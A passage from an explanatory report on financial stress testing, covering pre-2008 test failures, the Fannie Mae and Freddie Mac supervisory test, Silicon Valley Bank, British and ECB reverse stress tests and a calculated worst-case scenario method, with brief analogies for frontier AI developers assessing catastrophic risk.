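| Insurers' final loss after reinsurance | 1.7 |

The insurers' final loss is about 3% of the damage. If they excluded AI completely, they would lose nothing, and the companies would bear the whole £50 billion. Deaths widen the gap between insurers' losses and the total harm, because an insurer loses only what a policy pays for a death, and nothing if the victim had no cover. A developer that wants to know how much harm its model could do needs a figure for all of the damage, which insurers seldom have reason to calculate.

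## Choosing a scenario that is severe enough: the failures before 2008

A stress test can reveal a weakness only if its scenario is severe enough. In the years before 2008, banks, central banks and the International Monetary Fund (IMF) ran many stress tests, and nearly all suggested that the banks were sound. On 19 August 2008 the IMF reported that stress tests indicated Iceland's banking system was resilient. Within weeks the country was in a banking crisis. In *Stress-testing macro stress testing*, Borio, Drehmann and Tsatsaronis (2012) write that they know of no test of a whole financial system that detected the danger beforehand.

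### How analysts choose the severity

Analysts usually base the severity of a scenario on history. Some repeat a past crisis, while others choose a value far from the average, measured in standard deviations (a measure of how widely values spread). Alfaro and Drehmann report in *Macro stress tests and crises* that an IMF assessment of Britain used shocks of about three standard deviations. Even analysts who invent a scenario tend to judge its plausibility by past events. The severity therefore depends on which years they look at.

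In *Why banks failed the stress test* (2009), Haldane, then the Bank of England's executive director for financial stability, showed how much a test's severity depends on the years of data used. British rules required banks to simulate a stress severe enough to occur only once in 25 years. In the 25 years before 2007, the lowest figure for economic growth was −1.4%. In records going back to 1857, the average 1-in-25-year figure was −3.8%. A bank that relied on the recent record would have prepared for a recession little more than a third as deep as the longer record implied.

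The decade before the crisis was calmer still. If a bank defines a severe scenario as growth three standard deviations below the average, Haldane's figures give these results:

| Years used | Average growth | Standard deviation | "Severe" scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1998–2007 | 2.9% | 0.6 points | growth of 1.1% |
| 1857–2007 | 2.0% | 2.7 points | a fall of 6.1% |

With data from the calm decade alone, the severe scenario is an economy that keeps growing.

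The same mistake explains a remark from August 2007, when the chief financial officer of Goldman Sachs said his firm was seeing 25-standard-deviation moves several days in a row. If daily losses followed a normal distribution, a loss of 7.26 standard deviations would occur about once in 13.7 billion years, roughly the age of the universe, so Haldane offered the simpler explanation that the model was wrong.

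A longer record only partly solves the problem. As Alfaro and Drehmann point out, the economy has changed a great deal since the nineteenth century, so old data may describe a system that no longer exists.

### Why so few banks ran severe tests

Haldane blamed three problems. The first, which he called disaster myopia, is the tendency to underestimate the chance of a rare disaster, especially a kind that last happened long ago. The longer people go without a crisis, the less likely they think one is, and eventually they treat the chance as zero. Haldane thought officials had made this error as well as bankers, since the tests officials required before 2008 relied too heavily on the calm years.

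The second problem was that banks are connected. To know whether a borrower can repay, a bank may need to know who owes money to that borrower, and no single bank has this information. Haldane illustrated this with value at risk, defined here as the loss a bank should exceed only one time in ten. Adding data from the crisis raised this figure by almost 60% on average for a group of British banks. Assuming that other banks were in trouble at the same time raised it by about another 40% for the typical bank.

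The third problem was incentives. A few years before the crisis, the Bank of England and the financial regulator asked a group of bankers what scenarios they used, and the scenarios were very mild. The officials wondered whether the cause was disaster myopia or the difficulty of modelling connections between banks. One banker said that nobody had any reason to run a severe test and show it to management, because in such a crisis the staff would lose their bonuses and perhaps their jobs, and the government would have to rescue the bank anyway.

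This is one remark that an official recalled later, but it fits the broader evidence. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Principles for sound stress testing practices and supervision* (2009) drew on questionnaires, workshops and supervisors' own knowledge of the banks. It found that the scenarios banks called severe before the crisis produced losses of about three months' earnings at most, and typically much less. If the invented bank from the earlier sections earns $2 billion in an ordinary year, three months' earnings are $0.5 billion. Losing that much would lower its capital ratio from 11% to 10.5%, whereas the recession in the earlier example lowered it to 5.1%.

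Boards and senior managers often dismissed extreme scenarios as implausible, so risk managers at many banks struggled to win support for harsher tests. The Basel Committee also found that business units often ran their own tests without sharing information. At some banks, household lending staff were cutting back on subprime mortgages (loans to people with weak credit records) while traders remained optimistic about securities backed by the same kind of loan. A joint test could have used the lenders' knowledge to correct the traders' assumptions.

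Haldane proposed that the authorities should design the scenarios, partly because they ought to be less prone to disaster myopia. But one American supervisor had already tried this, with very poor results.

### Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac buy home loans from American lenders, or guarantee repayment to the investors who hold them. In mid-2008 they owned or guaranteed about $5.2 trillion of mortgages. A 1992 law created the Office of Federal Housing Enterprise Oversight (OFHEO) to supervise them and directed it to base a capital requirement on a stress test. OFHEO spent almost a decade designing the test, which took effect in 2002.

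Each company had to hold enough capital to survive ten years of bad conditions, plus 30% for management and operational problems. To set the severity, the law required OFHEO to find the worst losses on mortgages from at least two consecutive years, in neighbouring states with at least 5% of the US population. OFHEO chose loans from Arkansas, Louisiana, Mississippi and Oklahoma in 1983 and 1984. For the scenario, it used the path that house prices in that part of the country followed from 1984 to 1993.

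Both companies reported more capital than the test required in all 24 quarters that the rule was in force. In 2002 the economists Joseph Stiglitz, Jonathan Orszag and Peter Orszag concluded in a paper for the series *Fannie Mae Papers* that the companies' risk of insolvency was "effectively zero" if they met the standard. On 6 September 2008 the government judged both companies insolvent and took control of them. By 2015 they had received $187.5 billion from the US Treasury.

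Frame, Gerardi and Willen rebuilt the part of the test that covered 30-year fixed-rate mortgages, about three-quarters of the companies' business, in *The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing*. They found that the scenario was too mild. House prices fell by 11% in the scenario and by 18% in reality. Prices in the scenario also fell too late, after rising by 2% over the first ten quarters. Borrowers are most likely to default in the first few years of a loan, so the scenario was mildest when the newest loans were most vulnerable.

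The model that predicted defaults from house prices was also wrong. OFHEO had fitted it to loans made between 1979 and 1997 and never updated it, although lending changed a great deal in the following decade. In the older data, a borrower whose loan covered more than 90% of the home's price was about four times as likely to default as one whose loan covered less than 60%. In data from 2001 to 2008, such a borrower was 16 times as likely to default. During the crisis, actual defaults were four to five times what the model predicted, even when it was given the true path of house prices and interest rates, so a harsher scenario alone could not have removed the error.

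Frame and colleagues then calculated when a better test would have projected losses above the companies' minimum capital requirement, which was 0.45% of the mortgages they guaranteed. The table gives this date for each version of the test.

| Default model | House prices in the scenario | Losses exceed the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| OFHEO's original | OFHEO's path | third quarter of 2008 |
| OFHEO's original | actual path after 2006 | fourth quarter of 2007 |
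| Updated every quarter | OFHEO's path | fourth quarter of 2007 |
| Updated, with more data on borrowers and local conditions | actual path after 2006 | by the third quarter of 2006 |

Correcting either the scenario or the model would have given about nine months' more warning, and improving both would have given about two years. But nobody in 2006 could have known the path house prices would take. It is fairer to criticize OFHEO for not updating the model, which it could have done with data available at the time.

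Even with these changes, the test covered only loans already on the companies' books and assumed that they would make no new ones. More than half of the mortgages that defaulted in 2008 dated from 2006 and 2007, so a test run before those years could not include them. As a result, even the improved version implied that the companies could have survived the same crash two years earlier with no capital. Frame and colleagues find this implausible. The government's auditors had advised against including future loans because any assumption about them would be speculative. A frontier AI developer faces a similar choice about whether to include models it has not yet trained in its stress tests.

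OFHEO had reasons for not changing the test. It had to publish enough detail for anyone to reproduce the results, so each significant change required a long public process. It also depended for its yearly budget on Congress, where the companies had powerful supporters.

Frame and colleagues caution that a test was not necessarily badly designed just because its scenario was milder than what later happened. Supervisors could demand so much capital that the companies could never fail, but the cost might exceed the benefit. A national fall of 18% also had no precedent in the available house price records. By contrast, a reviewer in 2002 could have seen that a "stress" scenario with ten quarters of rising prices made little sense.

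### A comparison with 43 crises

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac might have been an unusual case, so Alfaro and Drehmann examined 43 banking crises in 30 countries since 1974. For each crisis, they built a simple model that forecast economic growth from past growth, using only data from before the crisis. They found the quarter in which growth had fallen furthest short of the model's forecast and used that shortfall as the shock. They then applied the shock a year before the crisis began and compared the resulting drop in growth with the actual one.

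| Crises | Number | Share in which the scenario was too mild |
|---|---|---|
| All | 43 | 67% |
| Before 2007 | 32 | 56% |
| 2007 and 2008 | 11 | 100% |
| After growth above 2% a year | 29 | 83% |
| After growth below 2% a year | 14 | 36% |

Scenarios based on history did worst after good times, when people are also least inclined to worry. The growth figures cover the three years before each crisis.

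The 11 recent crises were largely one global event, so they should not be counted as 11 independent failures. The study also covered only crises, so it does not show how often such a scenario would have been severe enough for an ordinary recession. Part of each fall in growth was caused by the banking crisis itself, an effect that such a simple model could not capture. But most of the models that central banks used at the time also left it out.

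A larger shock might not have solved the problem. In 28 of the 43 cases, the statistical relationships in the model broke down around the time of the crisis. For example, the gap between two short-term interest rates, a measure of strain in lending between banks, was usually 10 to 15 basis points before August 2007. It later rose above 300. Alfaro and Drehmann think any test assuming such a rise would have seemed implausible beforehand. If "severe but plausible" means "not much worse than anything on record", the standard excludes the events that matter most.

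### Why stress tests work better once a crisis has begun

Borio and colleagues argue that stress tests of a whole financial system are bad at giving early warnings, and not only because the scenarios are poorly chosen. One reason is that most models assume a fairly steady relationship between shocks and losses. In a real crisis, lenders and investors all try to withdraw at once, and a shock of ordinary size can break the system. A model that leaves out this reaction produces a large loss only if the shock is absurdly large.

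Another reason is what they call the "paradox of financial instability": the system looks strongest when it is most vulnerable. During a boom, few borrowers default, profits are high and rising prices make the collateral for loans look ample, so each bank starts the test in apparently excellent condition. Managers are also confident and less willing to believe a bad result.

These difficulties shrink once a crisis has begun. Everyone can see where the weakness lies, the starting figures are already poor, and managers take harsh scenarios seriously. A test can then help the authorities decide which banks need capital and which they should close. The 2009 US test, which helped restore confidence in the largest banks, took place during such a crisis.

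The argument is persuasive about the tests before 2008, but supervisors can design better ones. Borio and colleagues themselves suggest making scenarios harsher when lending and property prices rise far above their long-run trends, which they say can signal trouble a few years ahead. The Federal Reserve's current rules do something similar, and house prices fall nearly three times as far in its 2026 scenario as in the one OFHEO used.

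Borio and colleagues trust stress tests least as a source of early warning. This is more troubling for an AI developer, who needs early warning to prevent a first catastrophe.

### Silicon Valley Bank: a wrong scenario rather than a mild one

In 2023 several American banks failed even though there was no recession. The first large one to fail, Silicon Valley Bank, had grown from $71 billion in assets to $211 billion between 2019 and 2021, as Barr (2023) told the US Senate. It took deposits from technology companies and put much of the money into securities. When interest rates rose quickly, those securities lost value, and depositors rushed to withdraw their money.

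The Federal Reserve had never stress-tested the bank. According to Fortune's *Fed's stress tests failed to stop banking crisis* (2023), its average assets did not reach $100 billion until the end of 2021, too late for the 2022 test. But taking part might not have helped. CU Times' *Fed's bank tests overlooked risk of rapid rise in interest rates* (2023) reported that, except in 2013 and 2015, the official scenarios had almost always been recessions with falling inflation and sharply lower short-term interest rates.

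The Federal Reserve's rules encouraged this. *Multiple Scenarios in Stress Testing* (Barr 2023), a speech by the board's vice chair for supervision, explains that the severe scenario had to include unemployment of at least 10% and a steep fall in house prices. Such conditions have usually come with low inflation and falling interest rates, so a rule meant to guarantee severity made it harder to test for the shock that arrived.

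For a bank whose main risk is rising interest rates, a harsher recession scenario can make its stress test result look better. Suppose a bank holds $100 billion of bonds that lose about 5% of their value for each percentage point that rates rise, and gain as much when rates fall.

| Scenario | Change in interest rates | Change in value of the bonds |
|---|---|---|
| Mild recession | down 1 point | gain of $5 billion |
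| Severe recession | down 2 points | gain of $10 billion |
| Inflation | up 3 points | loss of $15 billion |

Even a stress test with rising rates could have missed the danger if it measured only capital. Silicon Valley Bank had classed most of these securities as ones it would hold until repayment, and accounting rules let a bank leave falls in their price out of its capital. The losses became urgent when depositors wanted cash, so a test of whether the bank could pay them was more useful. The bank's own liquidity tests repeatedly showed a problem, and managers responded partly by changing the tests' assumptions.

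A test can also apply an extreme shock to the wrong thing. Borio and colleagues reconstructed a common pre-crisis method for testing asset-backed securities, which are bonds repaid from a pool of loans. The method treated these securities like corporate bonds with the same credit rating. Their test started in February 2007 and assumed the worst default rates ever recorded for corporate bonds, essentially those of the Great Depression, and price falls three times as large as in the worst year since 1990. Actual prices still fell further in every rating category except the highest.

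The Swiss bank UBS counted certain mortgage-related investments as fully protected in its internal models, so it recorded no net exposure to them. Those investments became the main source of its losses. According to Borio and colleagues, the bank would have found no weakness in them even if it had used the actual crisis as its scenario.

In June 2023, Jerome Powell, then the Federal Reserve's chair, said it was hard to resist the tendency to "fight the last war", according to Bank Director's *Dispatches From the Last War*. Barr wanted to run several different scenarios, only one of which would affect capital requirements. The Federal Reserve had already tried an extra shock to trading portfolios, with a milder recession and more inflation than in the main test. The banks lost less, but the trading partners whose failure would hurt them most were different.

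### Checks on severity

A reviewer can check whether a scenario is severe enough without knowing how likely it is. These checks follow from the failures above:

- Recalculate the shock using a longer record. If the answer changes as much as it did for British growth, the scenario depends mainly on which years the analysts chose. This check is of little use where no record exists.
- Compare the loss with something familiar, such as a few months' profit. The Basel Committee tells supervisors to question a bank's methods when the effect of a stress test looks unrealistically small.
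- Look at when the damage begins. A scenario that leaves the first two and a half years almost untouched, as OFHEO's did, may miss the period of greatest danger.
- Reverse the direction of each important change. If interest rates fall in the scenario, see what happens when they rise.
- Increase the shock until the organisation fails. Borio and colleagues suggest that if the breaking point is unrealistically far away, the fault probably lies in the model. An AI developer could assume more and more skilled attackers until its safeguards fail. If its analysis finds that no attacker could ever succeed, it has probably left something out.
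- Compare the scenario with last year's. After a long boom it should be harsher, even though recent losses will have been small.
- Find out what has grown fastest since the data ended. Alfaro and Drehmann recommend starting with new products that are spreading quickly and businesses that make unusually large profits. For an AI developer, the equivalent would be abilities that its models have gained since it last wrote its scenarios.

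## How to run a reverse stress test

In a reverse stress test, an organisation assumes that it has failed and works out what could have caused the failure. This makes it harder to choose a mild scenario, calculate a small loss and conclude that the organisation is safe, as many banks did before 2008. In December 2008 the Financial Services Authority (FSA), then Britain's financial regulator, proposed making such tests compulsory.

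### The British rule

In *Stress testing: A regulators view*, a talk from April 2008, Dickon Brough of the FSA said the regulator had described reverse stress tests in 2005 as a way to explore a firm's "point of failure". The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision later noted that an industry group had also recommended them in August 2008.

The crisis gave the FSA a reason to insist on reverse stress tests. According to Risk.net's *FSA plans reverse stress tests*, the regulator thought British firms' tests were too weak to prevent another crisis like the 2007 run on Northern Rock, a mortgage lender. Firms often assumed that a market disruption would be short, and most had not seriously challenged their own business models. The FSA also suspected that managers prepared only for moderate events because they expected the authorities to step in during severe ones, and a banker had told officials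 much the same a few years earlier.

The FSA published its final rules in December 2009 and gave firms 12 months to comply, as MPA's *FSA strengthens stress testing* reported. The rules covered banks, building societies, most insurers and the larger investment firms. The requirement, set out in the PRA's *SYSC 20 Reverse stress testing* (2010), is that a firm must "test its business plan to failure" by identifying circumstances that would make the plan unviable and assessing how likely they are. If the risk of failure is unacceptably high, the firm must take effective measures to prevent or reduce it. The PRA, which inherited the rule, uses almost the same wording for banks in its chapter *Reverse Stress Testing*.

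Each firm decides what is unacceptable based on its risk appetite, the amount of risk it is willing to take. Owners who profit from a risky business may accept a higher chance of failure than the public would. The FSA therefore kept the power to impose measures if a firm did too little and its failure would threaten the regulator's objectives.

According to Finance Train's *FSA Proposed Changes to Reverse Stress Testing*, the FSA wanted a firm in trouble to last long enough to regain the market's confidence, shrink or find a buyer, or else for the authorities to close it in an orderly way. The FSA did not expect to prevent every failure.

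### Why failure can come before the money runs out

The FSA defined failure as the point when the market loses confidence in a firm and the firm can no longer carry out its business. For example, its trading partners might refuse to deal with it, or its shareholders might refuse to provide new capital. Either could happen well before the firm had used up its financial resources.

The invented bank from the earlier sections has $11 billion of capital, $60 billion of government bonds and $14 billion of loans to office developers in one city. If the developers default on $5 billion and the bank recovers half, it announces a loss of $2.5 billion and its capital ratio falls from 11% to 8.5%, still far above the 4.5% minimum. But large depositors don't know whether more losses will follow, so they try to withdraw $70 billion in four days. The bank can raise $60 billion by selling all its government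 bonds, but nobody will buy its loans that quickly. It closes with a capital ratio of about 8.5%. If the bank had defined failure as a ratio below 4.5%, its reverse stress test would have missed this scenario.

The definition fits insurers less well. The Actuarial Profession, the actuaries' professional body, responded to the proposal in *FSA Consultation Paper 08/24* (2009). It pointed out that many insurers had stopped selling policies and were simply paying old claims, and that these companies had generally had no trouble dealing with reinsurers and others. It saw no case for applying the test to insurers, and thought "business model stress test" would be a less misleading name. The FSA applied the rule to insurers anyway. It later suggested other events that could start an insurer's decline, such as the regulator withdrawing its authorisation or the auditors giving an adverse opinion.

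### From an endpoint to a causal account

The FSA gave firms no template. But the FSA's *Reverse stress-testing surgeries* (2011), a collection of answers to firms' questions, and later guidance together suggest a procedure with eight steps:

1. Fix the failure endpoint.
2. List what could produce it.
3. Build a causal account of each possibility.
4. Combine events.
5. Judge how plausible the scenarios are.
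6. Find early signs.
7. Decide what to change.
8. Take the results to the board.

The endpoint can be a number, such as a capital ratio below 4.5%, or an event, such as other banks refusing to lend. A number is easier to check, but an event may be closer to how the firm would fail. ICAEW, a professional body for accountants, suggests that a firm with several plausible definitions of failure may need a separate test for each. An endpoint such as "serious damage to our reputation" is too vague, because nobody could tell whether a scenario had reached it.

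A scenario should also end in failure even after the firm has taken every management action available to it today. Otherwise the firm will fill its list with crises it already knows how to survive.

The list of causes should be broad at first. The FSA let firms start with a cause (the market notices that the firm has lent too much to a risky sector), a consequence (other firms refuse to deal with it) or an impact (its income dries up). In a real failure these would happen in that order, but an analyst can start with the refusal to deal and work backwards to its causes and forwards to its effects.

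The FSA asked firms to look three to five years ahead and to include both slow and fast failures. A large fraud, for example, could destroy confidence as soon as somebody discovered it. Firms could also consider losing customers to competitors by being too cautious. The PRA's *Reverse stress testing* (2015) adds the failure of a major trading partner. A poor list of scenarios contains only last year's stress scenarios with bigger numbers. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision warned in 2009 that a "failure of imagination" could give a bank a false sense of security, and wanted experts from across the bank to contribute.

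The next step is to explain how each cause would lead to the endpoint. It is not enough, according to ICAEW, to change the assumptions in an existing model until it breaks. The invented bank might calculate that it breaches its minimum if firms default on about 22% of its corporate loans and it recovers half of what they owe. But the bank can do little with that figure until it knows why so many firms would default together. A causal account gives it something to investigate at each stage:

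| Event | What the bank can check today |
|---|---|
| Two large employers leave the city and offices stand empty | How much of the developers' rent comes from a few tenants |
| Developers default on $5 billion of loans | When the loans are due for repayment |
| The bank recovers only half | What a half-empty office building would sell for |
| Depositors try to withdraw $70 billion in four days | How much of its funding comes from a few large depositors |
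| The bank runs out of cash | How much it could raise in four days |

A weak account leaves out a link. Here, the link between the announced loss and the withdrawals is the easiest to leave out, because it depends on what depositors believe, and the bank's loan models do not cover it.

### Combining events and judging how plausible they are

A single event bad enough to destroy a firm may be so extreme that managers learn little from it. ICAEW suggests combining several milder events instead. For example, the invented bank might reach a loss of $6.5 billion by assuming that it loses $3 billion on offices, $2 billion when a trading partner fails and $1.5 billion through fraud.

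The plausibility of the combination depends mostly on how the events are connected. Suppose each has a 5% chance of happening in a given year. If they are independent, the chance of all three is 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05, or 1 in 8,000. But a property slump might also bring down the trading partner and expose the fraud. If the slump gives each of those a 50% chance, the chance of all three is 0.05 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 1 in 80. The analysts should therefore spend their time on what connects the events instead of adding unrelated misfortunes until the total is large enough.

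The events must also fit with how other firms would act. ICAEW advises firms to consider how competitors would respond to the same crisis, since some will act earlier and leave fewer options for the rest.

The British rule requires firms to assess likelihood, but the FSA did not insist on probabilities. Firms could start with many scenarios, drop the less relevant and less plausible ones, and rank the rest. Every scenario ends in failure, so the analysts only have to judge which would be the most likely explanation if the firm failed. People can often make that comparison without a record of past losses, which makes the method attractive to a frontier AI developer.

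A firm can't decide whether to act just by ranking scenarios by likelihood, because the ranking is the same whether the top two have yearly chances of 4% and 2% or of 0.04% and 0.02%. To decide whether a risk is "unacceptably high", somebody must still judge roughly how high it is. ICAEW says it may be appropriate to do nothing about a circumstance that is unlikely and would have to be very severe to harm the business. This is sensible for a familiar risk, but for an unprecedented one the firm has to guess the probability, and such guesses are what make likelihood scores unreliable. In a reverse stress test, the firm makes that guess only after working out how it could fail, so it at least has a specific scenario to judge.

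The most damaging mistake at this stage is to discard a scenario only because nothing like it has happened. The FSA required firms to document how they chose their final scenarios, but not to list the ones they rejected. Keeping that list is still worthwhile, because a scenario that seems far-fetched one year may seem plausible the next.

### From scenarios to decisions

For each remaining scenario, the firm looks for signs that would appear early enough for it to act. ICAEW says monitoring may be enough if the danger would develop slowly. The invented bank could track the number of empty offices in the city and stop lending when it rises. Monitoring the capital ratio would not warn the bank of a four-day run, because the bank may calculate the ratio only once a quarter, and in this scenario it would look healthy anyway. The bank can measure its dependence on large depositors now, but it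 has to reduce that dependence before a run begins.

The firm then decides what to change. The FSA suggested strengthening an existing management action until it would prevent the failure, or preparing the conditions for a new one. For instance, the invented bank may plan to borrow from the central bank against its corporate loans, but this will help within four days only if the central bank has already checked the loans and agreed how much it would lend against them.

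The PRA says a firm should also consider changing its business plan. If the invented bank cut its office loans from $14 billion to $6 billion, the same rate of default would cost it about $1.1 billion rather than $2.5 billion. A firm's measures must be realistic given the time it would have to react. A promise to "consider raising capital" isn't realistic if the scenario begins with investors losing confidence. Firms may also use the scenarios as a starting point for their recovery plans, which describe how they would survive severe stress.

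Finally, senior management or the board must review and approve the test at least once a year, and the firm must update it more often if markets change substantially. The FSA expected the board to do more than sign off the test. Directors should suggest events that could destroy the firm, challenge the results and approve changes to the method. They can do little of this if they see only a finished document. ICAEW warns that fixing the number of tests in advance can turn the exercise into box-ticking.

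Regulators can make it easier for firms to be honest by not using the results of a reverse stress test to set capital requirements directly. The FSA said it would not do so, although it might demand more capital if the results exposed wider weaknesses in how a firm managed its risks. This gave firms less reason to choose a convenient scenario, but executives still had to tell their board that the strategy they had designed could destroy the company.

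### The ECB's test of 110 banks

In 2026 the European Central Bank (ECB), which supervises the largest banks in the euro area, ran a reverse stress test on geopolitical risk. It normally gives all banks the same scenario. The ECB (2025) announced that it would instead give 110 banks the same result and ask each to find a geopolitical scenario that would produce it. The required result was a fall of at least 300 basis points in the CET1 ratio. About a fifth of the banks chose a larger fall.

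The ECB based that figure on past falls in capital ratios. The ECB's *2025 stress test of euro area banks* (2025) examined yearly changes in the capital ratios of European Union countries' banking sectors between 2008 and 2023. It used the Tier 1 ratio, which is slightly broader than CET1, because the ECB lacked CET1 figures for the whole period. A country's ratio fell over a year in 122 cases. The fall exceeded 200 basis points in 21 of these cases and 300 basis points in eight, and some falls were near 500. The median country's worst fall was 233 basis points.

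A fall of 300 basis points is therefore unusual for a whole country's banks, but it is less extreme than it looks. Governments put capital into many banks during those years, and banks sold assets, both of which made the falls smaller. A national figure also averages strong banks with weak ones, and a single weak bank can lose far more.

In the 2026 test, banks could assume that central banks would change interest rates but not that governments would provide new support. *Geopolitical risk reverse stress test of euro area banks* (2026), the ECB's report on the results, explains that prudent managers should not count on an extraordinary rescue. Excluding new government support addresses the FSA's earlier worry that managers left severe events to the authorities.

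The ECB asked each bank for the scenario that mattered most to it, rather than the most likely one. The banks named wars, disrupted energy supplies, sanctions, political instability and cyberattacks. About a quarter mentioned a conflict in the Middle East, including the closure of the Strait of Hormuz, a main route for oil shipments. Others chose a wider war in Ukraine or tensions around Taiwan. Some scenarios were ordinary recessions, while others combined a weak economy with high inflation. Interest rates rose in some and fell in others, whereas the official American scenarios before Silicon Valley Bank failed had nearly always assumed falling rates. Because the banks chose their own scenarios, the ECB got a variety that a single official scenario could not provide.

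Cyberattacks were the operational problem that banks named most often. Of the 110 banks, 86 listed them among the disruptions that could accompany their scenario, and 57 put them first. Failures at outside suppliers came next, with 44 banks. These counts strongly suggest what banks worry about, but they help little in estimating what an attack would cost, because the ECB did not count operational disruptions towards the 300 basis points. Several of the 24 banks that did not list cyberattacks still included attacks on critical infrastructure in their scenarios, mostly by assuming that borrowers would then fail to repay.

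### When a bank needs an unbelievable scenario

Some banks needed much larger shocks than others to lose 300 basis points. The ECB says that a bank that reaches this loss only in an implausibly extreme scenario may have little risk, or its models may not be sensitive enough to shocks.

Suppose one bank's model predicts that its capital ratio will fall by 100 basis points for every percentage point that the economy shrinks, so it reaches the target with a recession of 3%. Another bank's model predicts a fall of only 30 basis points for each percentage point, so that bank needs a recession of 10%. The second bank may have safer borrowers, or it may have built its model from a period in which few borrowers defaulted. A reviewer could start by comparing the model's predictions with the losses that the bank, or others with similar loans, suffered in an earlier recession. If those losses were much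 larger than the model predicts, the model is probably at fault.

If a model underestimates how much shocks hurt a bank, an ordinary stress test will make the bank look safe, and its managers have little reason to question a good result. A reverse stress test makes the flaw easier to notice, because the model will show the bank failing only in an implausibly extreme scenario, which the managers then have to defend. This advantage depends on somebody outside the team checking how extreme the scenarios are.

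### Losses that did not match the story

Most banks could explain how a geopolitical event would cost them money, but the ECB found that some of their calculations did not fit the scenario. Some banks' largest losses were not the ones their scenario implied, or their simulation had no clear connection to the loans most exposed to geopolitical trouble. Some models reacted far too much or too little to changes in the economy, and a few wrongly showed loan losses falling under stress. Some banks also assumed that they would keep expanding during a crisis, which would support their income.

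These faults are a particular danger when the analyst knows the answer in advance. A bank that must reach 300 basis points can adjust one assumption after another until the total matches, even if the separate losses make no sense together. A matching total is then no evidence that the calculation is sound, so a reviewer has to trace each event in the scenario to the loss it is supposed to cause.

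The banks also projected surprisingly little strain on their cash. The liquidity coverage ratio compares a bank's cash and easily sold assets with the cash it would expect to lose in a 30-day crisis, and should be at least 100%. The median bank's ratio fell only from 186% to 163%. Some banks' ratios for foreign currencies fell below 100%, but other banks assumed little or no change in theirs. Past crises suggest that capital and cash problems usually come together, because lenders and depositors pull back from a bank that has made heavy losses. A bank that leaves this reaction out of its test ignores the loss of confidence that the FSA treated as failure.

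The ECB said that most of these faults affected "some" or "several" banks, without giving numbers, and it did not publish any bank's full scenario. The results therefore show which faults can occur but give little idea of how common they were.

### Rescue plans that many banks would use at once

The banks also had to describe how they would limit the damage. The ECB found that their plans looked reasonable one at a time, but that many banks had the same plans:

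| Planned action | Share of banks |
|---|---|
| Improve computer resilience and recovery from cyberattacks | 74% |
| Suspend or cut dividends | 59% |
| Reduce or stop new business | 50% |
| Tighten lending standards | 47% |
| Sell portfolios or other assets | 40% |
| Raise capital or issue shares | 22% |

Forty per cent of 110 banks is 44 banks, which could all be trying to sell assets in the same crisis. To see why this matters, suppose the invented bank's capital ratio has just fallen by 300 basis points to 8%, leaving it with $8 billion of capital and $100 billion of risk-weighted assets. It plans to sell $20 billion of healthy corporate loans, which would reduce its risk-weighted assets to $80 billion.

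| Price for each $100 of loans | Loss on the sale ($ billion) | Capital left ($ billion) | CET1 ratio after the sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| $98 | 0.4 | 7.6 | 9.5% |
| $92 | 1.6 | 6.4 | 8.0% |
| $90 | 2.0 | 6.0 | 7.5% |

The sale works well if the bank is the only seller and gets $98, but it leaves the bank weaker than before if dozens of others are selling and it gets $90. For loans with a risk weight of 100%, a sale raises the capital ratio only if the percentage discount is smaller than the ratio. A sale therefore helps an already weak bank only if the discount is small.

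Cutting dividends is more reliable, because the bank keeps the money whatever its competitors do. But the ECB warns that banks may not have thought enough about how investors would react, and a bank that has just cut its dividend may struggle to sell them new shares. Half of the banks plan to reduce or stop new business, and if they all did so at once they could deepen the recession.

An individual bank can't easily correct for other banks planning the same action, because it doesn't know their plans. A supervisor that collects all the plans can at least report how many banks depend on the same action. AI developers could have a similar problem if several planned to call on the same few outside specialists after an attack.

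The ECB (2026) said its supervisors would follow up with banks whose plans were too optimistic, such as those that expected to sell loans or raise capital at ambitious prices. The results will not change its capital guidance, the extra cushion it normally bases on ordinary stress tests, but serious weaknesses in a bank's methods could affect that bank's binding requirements.

### A severe loss is not a failure

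A fall of 300 basis points in the CET1 ratio would be painful for most banks, but few would fail because of it. The banks in the ECB's ordinary 2025 stress test started with a combined ratio of 16%. A fall of 3 percentage points would leave 13%, almost three times the 4.5% minimum. The ordinary test produced a larger fall of 4 points, but the ECB warns against comparing the two tests because their methods differ so much.

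The same target also brings some banks much closer to failure than others:

| Starting CET1 ratio | After a fall of 300 basis points | Further fall needed to reach 4.5% |
|---|---|---|
| 16% | 13% | 8.5 points |
| 11% | 8% | 3.5 points |
| 8% | 5% | 0.5 points |

The ECB's exercise was a reverse stress test, but it did not test business plans to failure, which the British rule requires. A bank that starts at 16% can meet the target with a scenario of a bad recession, without considering what would make its depositors leave or its trading partners refuse to deal with it. This may be one reason the banks reported so little strain on their cash. Their rescue plans also began while most of them would still have had plenty of capital, when it is easier to sell assets or issue shares than on the edge of failure.

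A milder endpoint has two advantages. Supervisors can compare banks that all had to explain the same loss, and managers may take a scenario more seriously if it resembles a crisis they remember. But past crises then limit the severity again, this time through the size of the loss. A bank that wants to know what would destroy it has to continue past 300 basis points, until it can no longer do business.

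## Finding failure scenarios by calculation

Experts who choose failure scenarios by judgement may overlook a more plausible one. A bank that can describe the causes of its losses in numbers can search for failure scenarios by calculation instead. Many scenarios would cause the same loss, so the bank looks for the most plausible one among those whose loss reaches a chosen threshold.

### The most plausible way to lose a given amount

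A bank can measure a scenario's plausibility by how far it lies from what the bank expects. A 20% fall in house prices is less surprising if prices often move by 10% a year than if they rarely move by more than 2%. It is also less surprising alongside rising unemployment if the two usually go together. The Mahalanobis distance accounts for both, and is roughly the number of standard deviations between a scenario and the average one.

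Another hypothetical bank has lent heavily against homes and fails if its capital ratio falls by 6 percentage points. Its losses come from falling house prices and rising unemployment, which have a correlation of 0.5.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value for this bank |
|---|---|---|
| x | The scenario: how far each cause moves from its expected value | House price fall in %, unemployment rise in points |
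| a | The loss from one unit of each cause | 0.2 and 0.5 points of capital ratio |
| a·x | The total loss in the scenario | 0.2 × price fall + 0.5 × unemployment rise |
| L | The loss at which the bank fails | 6 points |
| Σ | The covariance matrix, which records how much each cause varies and how the causes vary together | Variances of 100 and 4, covariance of 10 |
| Σa | How strongly each cause varies together with the loss | 25 and 4 |
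| a′Σa | The variance of the loss | 7 |
| x* | The most plausible scenario in which the bank fails | To be found |

The standard deviations are 10% for house prices and 2 points for unemployment, so the variances are 100 and 4. The correlation is 0.5, so the covariance is 10 × 2 × 0.5, or 10.

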